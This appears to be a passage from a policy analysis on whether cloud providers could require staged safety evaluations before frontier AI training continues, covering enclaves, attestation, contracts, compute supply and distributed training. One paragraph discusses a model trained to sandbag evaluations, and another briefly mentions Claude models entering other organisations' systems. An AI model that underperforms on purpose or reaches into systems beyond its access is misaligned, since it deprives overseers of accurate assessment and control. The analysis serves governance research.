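According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), such methods still needed significant gains in efficiency before they would suit frontier models. Newer chips have since removed much of the problem, at least on a single machine. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without confidential mode on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With the right settings, running a model was only about 1% to 3% slower in confidential mode, but poor settings increased the slowdown to 30% or 40%.

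Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology, though their comparisons are careful. They did not test the enclave's security or measure traffic between machines, which a frontier model may need. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of speed on an older chip, although a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

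Training in confidential mode was 10% to 13% slower because the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another. If the same loss applied to the ninety-day run in the worked example, the run would take at least ten more days and, at $2.4 million a day, cost at least $24 million more. An evaluation takes far less computing than training, so a developer could readily accept a slowdown of a few per cent there. Using enclaves only for testing and serving the model would be cheaper, but it would not settle where the provider gets its first trustworthy hash.

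The most realistic trial so far, announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model from Google DeepMind. Trask and colleagues report that the model ran in an enclave on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the unused reserve of a private safety benchmark and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, an independent institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, and its staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

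Each party is supposed to approve code that the other may want to hide. The pilot's designers propose letting the parties black out parts of their code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, however, Google's code used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and agreed to it.

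Google also owned both the model and the cloud, and its own service verified the chip's report. Enclaves are meant to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire, but here the evaluator also had to trust the company whose model it was testing. Under a staged condition between an independent developer and a cloud provider, different companies would own the model and the cloud. An outside verification service would separate the roles further.

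Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own measurements. They found that the slowest part was now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. The parties could settle much of this when they sign a cloud contract, long before a training run reaches its first check.

### Building the check into the chip

Some researchers would go further and use the chip itself to help enforce the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that could report how much compute a training run had used, and where, without revealing the developer's secrets.

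Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could require evaluations at intervals during training and stop the run if a model exceeded a limit. These staged checks would not depend on the provider's willingness to enforce them.

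Chips that reliably count their own calculations do not exist yet. Ansari says they still require research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Many of today's cloud contracts will have expired by then. For the next few years, a provider will have to rely on the meters and enclaves it can already buy.

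### What a certificate cannot show

A certificate from an enclave shows that a particular program tested a particular model and gave a particular result, but the chip would also sign the result of a poor test.

The developer might also run the test several times and submit the best result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so scores vary between runs. A model with a 30% chance of passing each attempt would have about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the related point that a signed record ties one outcome to one state of the machine, but doesn't prove that the model would always produce that outcome. The evaluator can prevent selective reporting by keeping control of the encrypted questions, so that nobody can repeat the test without its help, or by requiring the enclave to record every attempt.

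Evaluations are harder to rely on when the developer may have trained the model to hide its capabilities by doing badly on them. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Their hardware might in principle confirm that no such training took place, but someone would have to examine how the developer trained the model, which the developer wants to keep private.

Finally, the certificate covers the model in the enclave, which may not be the one the public uses. Under Schnabl and colleagues' design, a second enclave rechecks the hash when the developer loads the model for customers, and each answer comes with proof that the tested model produced it. A provider could require this for models it hosts. But in *Beyond Training*, a later study of twenty mechanisms for controlling models in use, Ansari (2026) warns that although most have commercial technology behind them, their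 readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a state-level operator.

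## Whether providers have the bargaining power and the motive to refuse service

A provider controls the machines, so it can stop a training run at any time. Whether it would stop a frontier developer's run depends mostly on what it would lose. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the large compute contracts on public record, and several of their suppliers also own shares in them, finance them or compete with them.

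### How much business rests on two customers

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power at face value. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion, Anthropic's total $671.5 billion, and those of Microsoft, the third-largest buyer, total $70.9 billion. The tally includes "up to" amounts that the buyers may never have to pay, and it leaves out data centre leases to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

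Anthropic's own figures are firmer because it has filed to sell shares to the public. Its compute commitments had grown from about $895 billion to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI has not filed, so its figures come from suppliers and announcements.

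Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, set out the terms on which Anthropic can leave. With AIStockWire's figures for OpenAI, the main contracts look like this:

| Supplier and customer | Value | Who can end the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and OpenAI | About $300 billion | Not public |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $250 billion | Not public |
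| Google and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic, only if Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $110.0 billion | Anthropic, only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | At least $44.9 billion | Anthropic, for a serious unfixed breach, or in part for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in January and March 2027 |
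| CoreWeave and OpenAI | Up to $22.4 billion | Partly cancellable |

Sean calculates that Amazon's contract with Anthropic equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in orders that AWS had outstanding on 30 September. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI at $248 billion combined, which would be 43% of that total if the full amount were still outstanding.

SpaceX is more exposed because it makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Among specialist providers, CoreWeave got 30% of its revenue in the September quarter from a single customer, and Nebius got 33% of its revenue from one (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*). Each company's accounts identify that customer only by a letter. CoreWeave's order book stood at $132.5 billion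 (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*), so OpenAI's contracts would make up about 17% of it if CoreWeave had delivered none of the capacity yet.

Investors see cloud providers' success as tied to that of their customers. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that had been circulating. The gap arose because the two figures counted different things, but CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*. A provider that announced it had suspended OpenAI over a safety test should expect its shares to fall at least as much.

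### How a fixed commitment binds both sides

Anthropic cannot leave its three largest cloud contracts just because it dislikes a provider's policy. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. These terms appear to put a provider in a strong position to impose a safety check.

But the one general ground for ending the commitment is a serious breach by the supplier, and withholding promised machines could well qualify. Suppose Amazon suspended a single training run over a worrying test result, with no contractual right to do so. If Amazon did not restore the service in time, Anthropic could try to end the whole agreement, and Amazon could lose what remained of a $110 billion commitment.

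A staged safety condition written into the contract would remove most of that risk, because a suspension the contract allows is not a breach. It might also cost the provider little. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon runs until 2036, so a three-week pause need not reduce what Anthropic eventually pays. But the exceptions to the minimum might cover capacity that Amazon withheld, so the condition would need careful drafting. Anthropic can cancel batches of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. If Microsoft held back a batch until it received a safety report, Anthropic might cancel that batch and spend the money elsewhere, unless the contract treated it as delivered.

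Providers can ask for such a clause before 2033 or 2036, because every request for more machines reopens the negotiation. Anthropic and Google signed their hosting deal in March 2026 and amended it through October, and the stated minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart. Anthropic was also short of capacity. Rijo reports that it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a significantly higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. A developer that is paying extra to get compute quickly might accept a safety clause as well. But the provider would have to want the clause enough to use bargaining power on it instead of on a better price.

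A start-up that rents 200 chips on AWS's standard terms has much less bargaining power than Anthropic. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it pays about $4.4 million a year, or 0.04% of Anthropic's minimum, which averages $11 billion a year. AWS could impose a safety check on the start-up tomorrow by posting new terms and would lose little revenue if it left, but 200 chips are far too few to train a frontier model.

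### SpaceX's claim that it can take its chips back

One large provider has publicly claimed a right to refuse service on safety grounds. After SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic in May 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that the condition was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract.

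Musk also described something like a check before access. In posts reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they keep Claude "good for humanity", and was then comfortable leasing them the site. He said SpaceX would supply other AI companies that took the right steps. Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and saw a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk named no test, threshold or outside evaluator in the posts, so Anthropic could not know beforehand what would make it lose access to the machines.

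SpaceX's ordinary right to end the lease is much clearer, and it has discussed using that right for other purposes. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports Musk as saying that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if compute became very scarce, though he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and re-sign at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice but to pay. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) quotes Musk's reply that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap.

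The threat of cancellation gives a provider considerable bargaining power. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two and a half to four months of rent at the $1.25 billion a month it was then paying. The deals have since grown, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything they cover.

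SpaceX will therefore soon have the power the proposal requires. But a provider that can cancel for any reason can use that right to raise prices as easily as to promote safety, and the developer may be unable to tell which it intends. Anthropic might prefer a narrow safety condition with a named evaluator and a deadline if SpaceX gave up some of its freedom to cancel in exchange.

Outsiders can hardly check what cloud providers and AI developers have agreed. Cape Fear Advisors report that SpaceX relied on the 90-day exit to justify leaving its Anthropic agreements out of its public filings. Anthropic did publish financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chip designer. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found large parts blacked out, and his list of the exhibits includes no master cloud agreement. One of these contracts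 could contain a safety condition that the public doesn't know about.

### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also obtained rights to consultation, some control, or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services, and the partners shared sensitive technical and business information. Frontier developers have thus accepted terms that go well beyond price and capacity when a supplier had something they badly wanted.

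Anthropic's more recent deals release money in stages. Zinner reports that Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google bought about $10.0 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, partly tied to revenue targets. These terms have a measurable trigger and a clear consequence, as a staged safety condition would, but they reward growth. If Amazon held back machines until an evaluation was finished, it might also delay the milestone that releases its own investment.

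Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic give them little formal control over safety. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners. Amazon and Google would therefore need a contract to impose a safety condition, because they could not vote one through.

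A provider that owns part of a developer has a reason to be lenient. Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so a delayed model costs it sales as well as rent, and perhaps some of the value of its shares in Anthropic. A provider that competes with the developer has the opposite incentive. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and could use a failed evaluation to slow down a competitor and take back the chips. Google is both a part-owner and a competitor, so it is hard to predict whether it would be lenient.

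Test results are commercially valuable too. Forlini reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. A rival could learn a lot about an unreleased model's abilities from a detailed safety evaluation. The developer would probably insist that an independent evaluator, rather than the provider, decide whether the model passes, and that the provider receive only that result. That would also reduce the provider's opportunity to favour a company it partly owns.

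### The cost of acting alone

If only one provider adopts a staged condition, it has to compensate customers for the inconvenience. In the earlier worked example, a developer rented 40,000 chips at $2.4 million a day, or $216 million for a ninety-day run. If the developer expected the checks to leave the machines idle for ten days in total, it would want a discount of about $24 million, or 11%, to choose that provider over an otherwise identical one, and more if the delay let a competitor release first. The provider would bear the whole loss of revenue, even though everyone would benefit from preventing a disaster.

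Refusing a customer costs a provider less when chips are scarce, because another customer would quickly take the machines. When chips are plentiful, refusal costs more, and the provider might quietly waive the safety condition to keep its customer. A safety rule that depended on the provider's goodwill would therefore be weakest when developers could most easily expand.

If all the large providers adopted the same condition at once, none would need to offer the discount. That would raise questions of competition law, and each provider would have to trust that the others were enforcing the rule.

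Liability could make it worthwhile for a provider to require safety tests even if its competitors did not. Suppose a law made a provider pay up to $10 billion if it supplied a training run without evidence of a safety test and the model later caused a disaster. If requiring the test made that payment half a percentage point less likely, the test would be worth up to $50 million to the provider, about twice the discount. A badly designed law could have the opposite effect. If a provider could be held liable for reading a worrying report but not for failing to request one, its lawyers would tell it not to ask.

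Insurers could demand evidence of safety testing before covering a provider. Marine insurers commonly expect a ship to hold a certificate from a classification society, a body that inspects ships against technical standards, and few commercial shipowners can manage without insurance. But marine insurers have long experience of how ships sink, while there is no comparable record of disasters caused by frontier models. Insurers may therefore find it easier to exclude such disasters from the policy than to set testing requirements.

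Lenders would probably oppose a contract condition requiring staged safety checks at first. Specialist providers such as CoreWeave borrow against their customers' contracts to buy chips, so their lenders want the customers' payments to continue uninterrupted. They might accept the condition if customers had to keep paying while service was suspended.

A lender could also penalize a developer without shutting off its machines. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of cash for Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. A future agreement could count a missed safety evaluation as a breach. The developer could keep training, but it would have a strong financial reason to complete the evaluation.

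### When the government is the customer

Government purchasing rules could have a similar effect. If agencies bought cloud services only from providers that used staged conditions, a provider that dropped the conditions would risk losing government work. The US government is a large enough customer for this to matter, but in 2026 it used its buying power to fight a supplier's restrictions.

In February the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep it out of military contracts, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic included the dispute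 among the risks it described to investors in October.

Anthropic was limiting what a customer could do with a finished model, whereas a staged condition would require tests and might not restrict any particular use. A cloud provider would still notice what happened, because if its condition delayed a model that the military wanted, it could face the same customer and a competitor might replace it just as quickly. But Anthropic kept its restrictions despite the consequences, so a supplier with strong enough reasons can refuse a very powerful customer.

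### Why a provider might act anyway

A provider's own security is probably its most immediate reason to act. The Claude models that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 reached them over the internet, but a model trained on rented machines is already inside the provider's data centre, close to its management software and other customers' data. Even a provider unconcerned about distant catastrophes therefore has reason to want proof that a model skilled at hacking is properly isolated. It can also explain that demand to the developer without judging the model's knowledge of biology or its general trustworthiness.

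Reputation also gives providers a motive to refuse service. Euronews reports that in early 2026 Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, along with images of minors, and that regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States opened investigations. The same corporate group owned both Grok and the machines it ran on. An outside provider would get less blame for a customer's model, but journalists and regulators would still ask what it had known, particularly if it owned shares in the developer or sold the model.

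Amazon also has a great deal to lose if Anthropic has a serious accident. Its shares in Anthropic, its loans and the rest of its cloud contract would be worth less if the US government took Claude off the market, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June. Amazon might therefore reasonably accept a three-week delay to avoid a shutdown.

Anthropic has given its suppliers ample warning of the risks. Its prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reports. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in November that it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI is dramatically speeding up progress. A provider could use that threshold as a trigger, and Anthropic would find it awkward to call its own definition arbitrary.

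These motives are real, but they give providers more reason to apply pressure quietly than to suspend service publicly, which could hurt their own share price and invite a lawsuit. A provider with a large stake in its customer would more likely ask privately for another test or take longer to approve the next batch of machines. If a provider adopted a formal condition on its own, a plausible first step would be to require an outside security review before a developer could run a new model on a large cluster. The provider could justify this requirement as protection for its other customers and add it when the developer next asked for more chips.

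## Whether a refused developer can get computing power elsewhere

Refusing service stops a training run only if the developer can't do the run on other machines. Google, Meta and SpaceX train mostly on chips they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a provider could in principle refuse them, but they now have so many suppliers that a single refusal might only delay them by a few weeks.

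### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. The other owners include CoreWeave and dozens of smaller specialist clouds, Chinese companies, and research laboratories.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names the main suppliers.

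| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

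OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 48% of the total, so a staged safety condition in every rental contract would have covered a little under half of the compute that these five developers were using. The ranges are wide, particularly for Google and Meta, which do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work such as recommending videos.

### Developers that no provider can refuse

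Google is the most independent of the five. It designs its own AI chips, which supply around three quarters of its compute according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do. SpaceX has enough machines to rent some to Anthropic and Google. Amazon and Microsoft also train models on their own chips, although Epoch AI considers their internal labs much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

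Meta owns chips but also rents computing power. In late 2025 it began signing large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that it will use much more compute than it owns as those deals take effect. A safety-check condition in those contracts would apply only to the rented machines, so Meta could run its advertising systems there and keep frontier training on its own chips, where no provider could ask for a safety report.

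The condition would therefore apply unevenly. Google could delay Anthropic's next model over a missing evaluation while training its own competing model with no outside check. Anthropic would certainly point this out in negotiations, with good reason.

### Another provider, or several at once

The earlier worked example used 40,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. That is 2.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and 3.4% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI says that a developer with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Today's largest runs may need many more chips than the example, but a developer that lost one cluster could probably find another within its own fleet. Taking those chips away from its researchers or customers would harm the developer, but much less than giving up the model.

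Both companies have been adding suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that in November OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of capacity over six years from a smaller cloud company. By Epoch AI's figures, an installed H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, so the cluster in the worked example would draw about 58 megawatts, and this one contract provides nearly eight times that.

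Losing a whole supplier would be far worse. Amazon's own chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, measured by power, and nobody could replace that much capacity quickly. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Supply was tight in 2026, and by May the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30%.

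If the provider suspends only the training run in question, which is the proportionate response, the developer can move the run to other machines. If it withholds all its services, the developer can't quickly get around the refusal, but the provider harms millions of users over one unfinished test. A partial solution is for the provider to refuse to train or serve that model on any of its equipment until the evaluator has reported. The developer could still use machines that belong to someone else.

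The trigger is also harder to apply when a developer uses several suppliers. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own machines, and that a customer refused by one can divide its compute among others. The run in the worked example uses 86.4 million chip-hours. Divided equally among five providers, that is 17.3 million each, below the first trigger of 20.4 million. The contract would have to make the developer count its compute across all suppliers, and an auditor would have to add up the bills. This is feasible because the large developers are hiring auditors anyway, but it relies on the developer to disclose every supplier.

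A refusal could have more effect if spare capacity runs out. The five developers in the table were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple extrapolation by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, and their joint share grows from about 20% to about 80% within five years. A developer that needed such a large share of the world's chips would have few alternatives if one of the big owners refused it.

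### Providers abroad

The five largest owners are all American, and they could apply the same contract terms in their data centres overseas. To escape the terms by going abroad, a developer would need a provider independent of these companies.

A developer refused by an American cloud provider has some alternatives abroad. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest, and these made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies own most of them, according to Epoch AI. A government that had helped to pay for a large data centre might welcome a frontier developer as a tenant and see little reason to insist on an American company's safety rules. But the capacity is spread over many countries, and the developer would have to trust a new provider, and perhaps its government, with the weights of its best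 model.

The position is different for Chinese developers, who use American clouds much less. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, and Epoch AI separately estimates how many smuggled chips have arrived there. Chinese companies can also rent machines outside China. An American provider's condition would cover only what they rented from that provider.

### Leased buildings and a developer's own chips

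OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to depend less on the cloud companies. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a site with more than five times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also discussed putting about 300 megawatts of chips it designed into a building leased from SB Energy, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. If those chips were as efficient as OpenAI's fleet was in 2025, they would equal roughly 275,000 H100s, or almost seven of the clusters in the worked example.

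Anthropic still owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. In 2026 it opened the first site in its Anthropic Direct programme, under which it commits to a building before choosing the chips.

Anthropic will therefore still depend on other companies, but increasingly on landlords, equipment lessors and operators. Any of them could put a safety condition in a lease, but they have even less experience of AI safety than a cloud provider and also have to satisfy their lenders. Anthropic has already signed these leases, which begin between 2026 and 2028, so a condition that the cloud providers adopted in 2030 would probably cover a smaller part of its compute than one they adopted now.

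A developer can set up its own computing site with a year or two of warning, but not in the middle of a training run. A safety-check condition would therefore work best against a developer that did not expect to fail the test.

### Training spread over many sites

Distributed training does not require all the chips to be in one place. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes. This reduces communication between sites so much that an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

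Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how far a determined developer could get this way. The study assumes a regulator that registers all but very small clusters, and a well-funded developer that uses only clusters below the limit, with slow connections, for up to two years. It converts the operations that the chips perform into the amount of ordinary training that would have the same effect:

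single-cluster equivalent = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted equivalent = single-cluster equivalent × χ

The efficiency η lies between 0 and 1 and is the product of several losses:

- The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes about 2% to 10% of the compute.
- The sites compress the updates they send each other, which wastes about 1%.
- Averaging copies that have learned from different data is usually the largest loss. It leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute effective, and less as the number of copies grows.
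- If the model is too big for one site, several sites have to share it, which causes a further loss.

The second factor, χ, reflects the limited memory of small sites. The developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal, so the same number of operations produces a less capable model.

At 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, η is about 0.37, so the chips have to do about 2.7 times as much work as they would in one cluster. This fits Rahman's estimate that distributed training costs about three times as much at this scale. The hardware would cost about $31 million, rising to $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. At that larger scale, χ is about 0.21, so the model would be only as good as one from an efficient single-cluster run a fifth of the size. Rahman considers the χ penalty too harsh for models only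 slightly smaller than ideal, because developers often choose smaller models to save money on serving them, but here the model is far smaller than ideal.

These figures rest on a lot of extrapolation. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. The efficiency factors come from experiments with smaller models and at most 16 copies. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass the legal thresholds, but much less confident about the exact numbers above 10²⁶.

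The two-year limit also depends on a treaty having slowed AI progress. At the current pace, Rahman puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake anything longer. The same hardware would do less than a fifth as much work in that time as in two years. Rahman argues that shorter runs could still cross the thresholds, but a developer in a hurry would need to buy far more chips.

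Rahman considers existing technical countermeasures insufficient. Limiting internet bandwidth and monitoring traffic would probably fail. Chip registries look more promising because spreading out a training run takes more chips in total. Rahman also recommends rewards for whistleblowers, inspections, limits on the memory and speed of unregistered clusters, and ordinary intelligence and police work. Most of these measures require a government, and a cloud provider could not carry them out through its contracts.

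OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to respond to a late safety report by spreading chips over hundreds of small sites, because three weeks of idle machines would cost about $50 million in the worked example, a small fraction of $3.8 billion. The more relevant option for them is to train across a few large data centres with fast connections. Rahman finds that larger sites need much less extra hardware, and cites an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), who thought it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. A single run could then span several cloud providers at a tolerable cost, which is another reason for the contract to count compute across all of them.

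### Abilities that do not come from a large training run

All of this assumes that a dangerous model needs a very large training run. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that more and more ability comes from other sources: extra compute at the time of use, the system around the model, and restricted assets such as classified data.

A model can use extra compute by reasoning for longer, or by trying a problem many times and combining its answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open model, Qwen3-4B, that matched a larger reasoning model from OpenAI this way. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a developer uses 10²⁴ training operations to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. The cluster in the worked example performs 10²⁴ operations in about 20 hours, three weeks before the first safety check would be due.

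The system around the model includes its tools, its instructions and any further training for a narrow purpose. In 2024 Google DeepMind connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the combined system, called Big Sleep, found a previously unknown security flaw. Outsiders have since built similar systems. Such work takes skill but little compute, and it can happen months after the model has passed its last check. According to research that Goemans and colleagues cite, specialised training data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

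Goemans and colleagues would keep checks on models, because extra compute and better tools achieve more when the underlying model is strong. They suggest asking what a person with given resources could achieve with the model in a given time. A cloud contract could apply the same idea by specifying how much compute and which tools evaluators must have, and by requiring a new test when much better tools appear. This would help with a developer's own model as long as the developer controls it.

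A usage agreement would not help once anyone can download the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough to pass the first trigger in the worked example. Someone who downloads it needs no training compute and may run it on privately owned machines, where no cloud agreement applies. Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leading closed ones. A provider can delay the original release if the model is trained on its cloud, but Meta owns its chips and most Chinese developers do not train on American clouds.

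### Serving a model also takes compute

The best response to these problems is to apply the condition to deployment, because a developer might train a model on its own machines or a small supplier's and still need the big clouds to sell it. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, which implies that it used something like 870,000 H100 equivalents to serve around a billion people. That is more than 20 times the size of the cluster in the worked example.

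If the five largest owners of AI compute all refused to serve an untested model, about 29% of the world's supply would remain. That was nearly 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, counting all chips sold. A single training run would easily fit within that. A service for a billion users would need around 15% of it, and the developer would have to outbid existing customers at dozens of companies, some of them in China. The developer might secure that much compute in a year or two, but could not do so within a month.

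The share of compute that a deployment condition would affect varies between developers. Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI, so such a condition would not have affected most of its compute. It would also not apply to a model that a company used only for its own research, unless the contract covered internal use.

A condition on large-scale serving also does not prevent small-scale misuse. A criminal group that wants to attack a few hospitals needs only enough chips to run a model for itself. If it rented them, the provider would see one small customer among many. Ansari points out that checks at this level have to handle huge numbers of small automated requests, and that monitoring these requests intrudes much more on privacy than monitoring a training run.

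### Which developers the condition would bind, delay or miss

The condition would bind OpenAI and Anthropic if most of their main suppliers adopted it, largely because neither company could serve its customers without those suppliers. It would also bind a smaller developer that rented a large cluster from one provider and had no other machines. These companies could still prepare an alternative, but doing so would take a year or more and a great deal of money.

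If only one or two cloud providers required staged safety checks, OpenAI and Anthropic could move a training run to another supplier within weeks, provided they were willing to take chips from other work. That delay would still be useful if the evaluator needed only a few weeks, because the developer would then gain almost nothing by moving.

The condition would cover almost none of Google's or SpaceX's work. It also would not cover Meta's work on its own chips, Chinese developers that do not rent from the providers concerned, or people who run downloaded models on their own hardware.

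## Whether the condition should come from the provider or from the law

The last premise is that the cloud provider is an appropriate party to decide whether a developer may continue. Somebody has to write the safety rule, judge whether a model meets it, and withhold computing power if it does not. When a developer rents its hardware, only the provider can withhold computing power, but a legislature could write the rule and an independent evaluator could judge the model. People disagree mainly about how many of these jobs the provider should have.

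### Three views of the provider's role

The case for leaving the condition to providers starts from freedom of contract, under which a business may normally choose its customers and terms. As Heim and colleagues noted in 2024, a provider can add a safety rule without waiting for a government. It can also apply the rule in its data centres abroad without a treaty. If the rule is foolish, customers can move to a provider with a better one, though they can also switch to avoid a sensible rule.

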